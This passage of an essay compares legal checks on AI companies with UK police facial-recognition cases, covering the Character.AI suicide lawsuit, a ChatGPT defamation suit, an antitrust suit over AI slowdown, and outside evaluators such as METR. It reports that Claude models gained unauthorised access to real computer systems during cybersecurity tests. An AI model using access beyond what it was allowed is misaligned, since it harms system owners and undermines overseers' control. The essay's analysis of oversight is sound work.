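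Apollo and Transluce can also report how their limits affected their conclusions. But in all three cases, the organisation under review decides what to do about the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give them little weight in their decisions.

### Families sue Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

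In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to accept that argument so early in the case. She let most of the claims proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product.

That autumn, Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took effect on 25 November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

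Garcia's lawsuit probably did not cause the ban on its own. Other families had sued, regulators were asking questions, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. Still, the company removed a central feature for a whole group of users about 13 months after she sued. Neither British case about live facial recognition led to a comparable limit on whom the police could scan.

Smaller harms are harder to sue over. ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025 because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him. The ruling gave OpenAI little reason to change the product beyond keeping its warnings.

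As in the Kentucky arrest case, the possible cost to the defendant grows with the harm, but someone must first suffer a serious, provable injury.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

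The plaintiffs sued six days after Altman pledged to bring evaluators inside OpenAI. By comparison, Bridges sued 16 months after South Wales Police first used its live facial recognition cameras.

The subscribers still have to prove there was an agreement, and several executives supporting the same policy in public may not be enough. The legal threat could still make companies more cautious about coordinating on safety. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks between companies, though Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

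The lawsuit also shows an imbalance in who can sue. Customers can claim that a slowdown costs them money or deprives them of a better product now, while people who fear a disaster from faster development generally cannot show an injury until it happens.

### What carries over from the police cases

The legal arguments that worked against South Wales Police mostly do not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, while judicial review and the equality duty apply to public bodies and others carrying out public functions. None of the three normally covers a private company that offers a chatbot to the public, although data protection law can still require the company to complete an impact assessment.

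The equality ruling may still affect general-purpose models indirectly. A British police force or hospital that bought one could not use its supplier's secrecy as an excuse, just as South Wales Police could not, so it might have to ask the developer for evidence that users cannot get on their own.

Much of what AI companies do is also harder to see than a police van with cameras on its roof. Between January and July 2026, outsiders could not have known that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

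Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found transcripts its search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The outside evaluator's request for evidence thus helped uncover the fourth incident before METR had examined anything.

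Anthropic could search for these incidents because it had kept the records, whereas the police delete unmatched faces. An AI company may therefore have far better evidence than the police of what its system did, but outsiders can check the system against that evidence only if they can obtain it. Claimants in American civil cases can demand internal documents, but a settlement usually ends that process before the public sees much of them.

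Speed is a bigger problem for checks on AI. METR's second review of the August report came out 113 days after the date it assessed. Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. At that pace, 113 days would bring about as much progress as seven months used to. If a court case lasted 22 months, as Bridges's did, the court would probably be ruling on a model that few people still used.

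However, rules for a whole service can outlast a particular model. Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations for under-18s applies whichever model runs the chatbot, just as a limit on watchlists still applies after the police upgrade their software. Lawsuits may therefore achieve more by targeting how a company offers its product than by targeting one model's mistakes.

Some harm cannot be undone in either field. People remember being arrested, and no settlement could bring back Garcia's son. But South Wales Police could stop scanning on the day it lost its case, and no copies of its system kept running elsewhere. An AI company can also switch off a model on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) or someone has stolen them, it cannot recall the copies.

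The catastrophes METR assesses could also cost far more than any company could pay, which is one of Shavell's reasons for setting rules in advance. METR's access during training gives it a chance to warn Anthropic while the company can still act. But Anthropic can ignore the warning, as the Met did with the Essex report, and the public may not see the evidence behind it.
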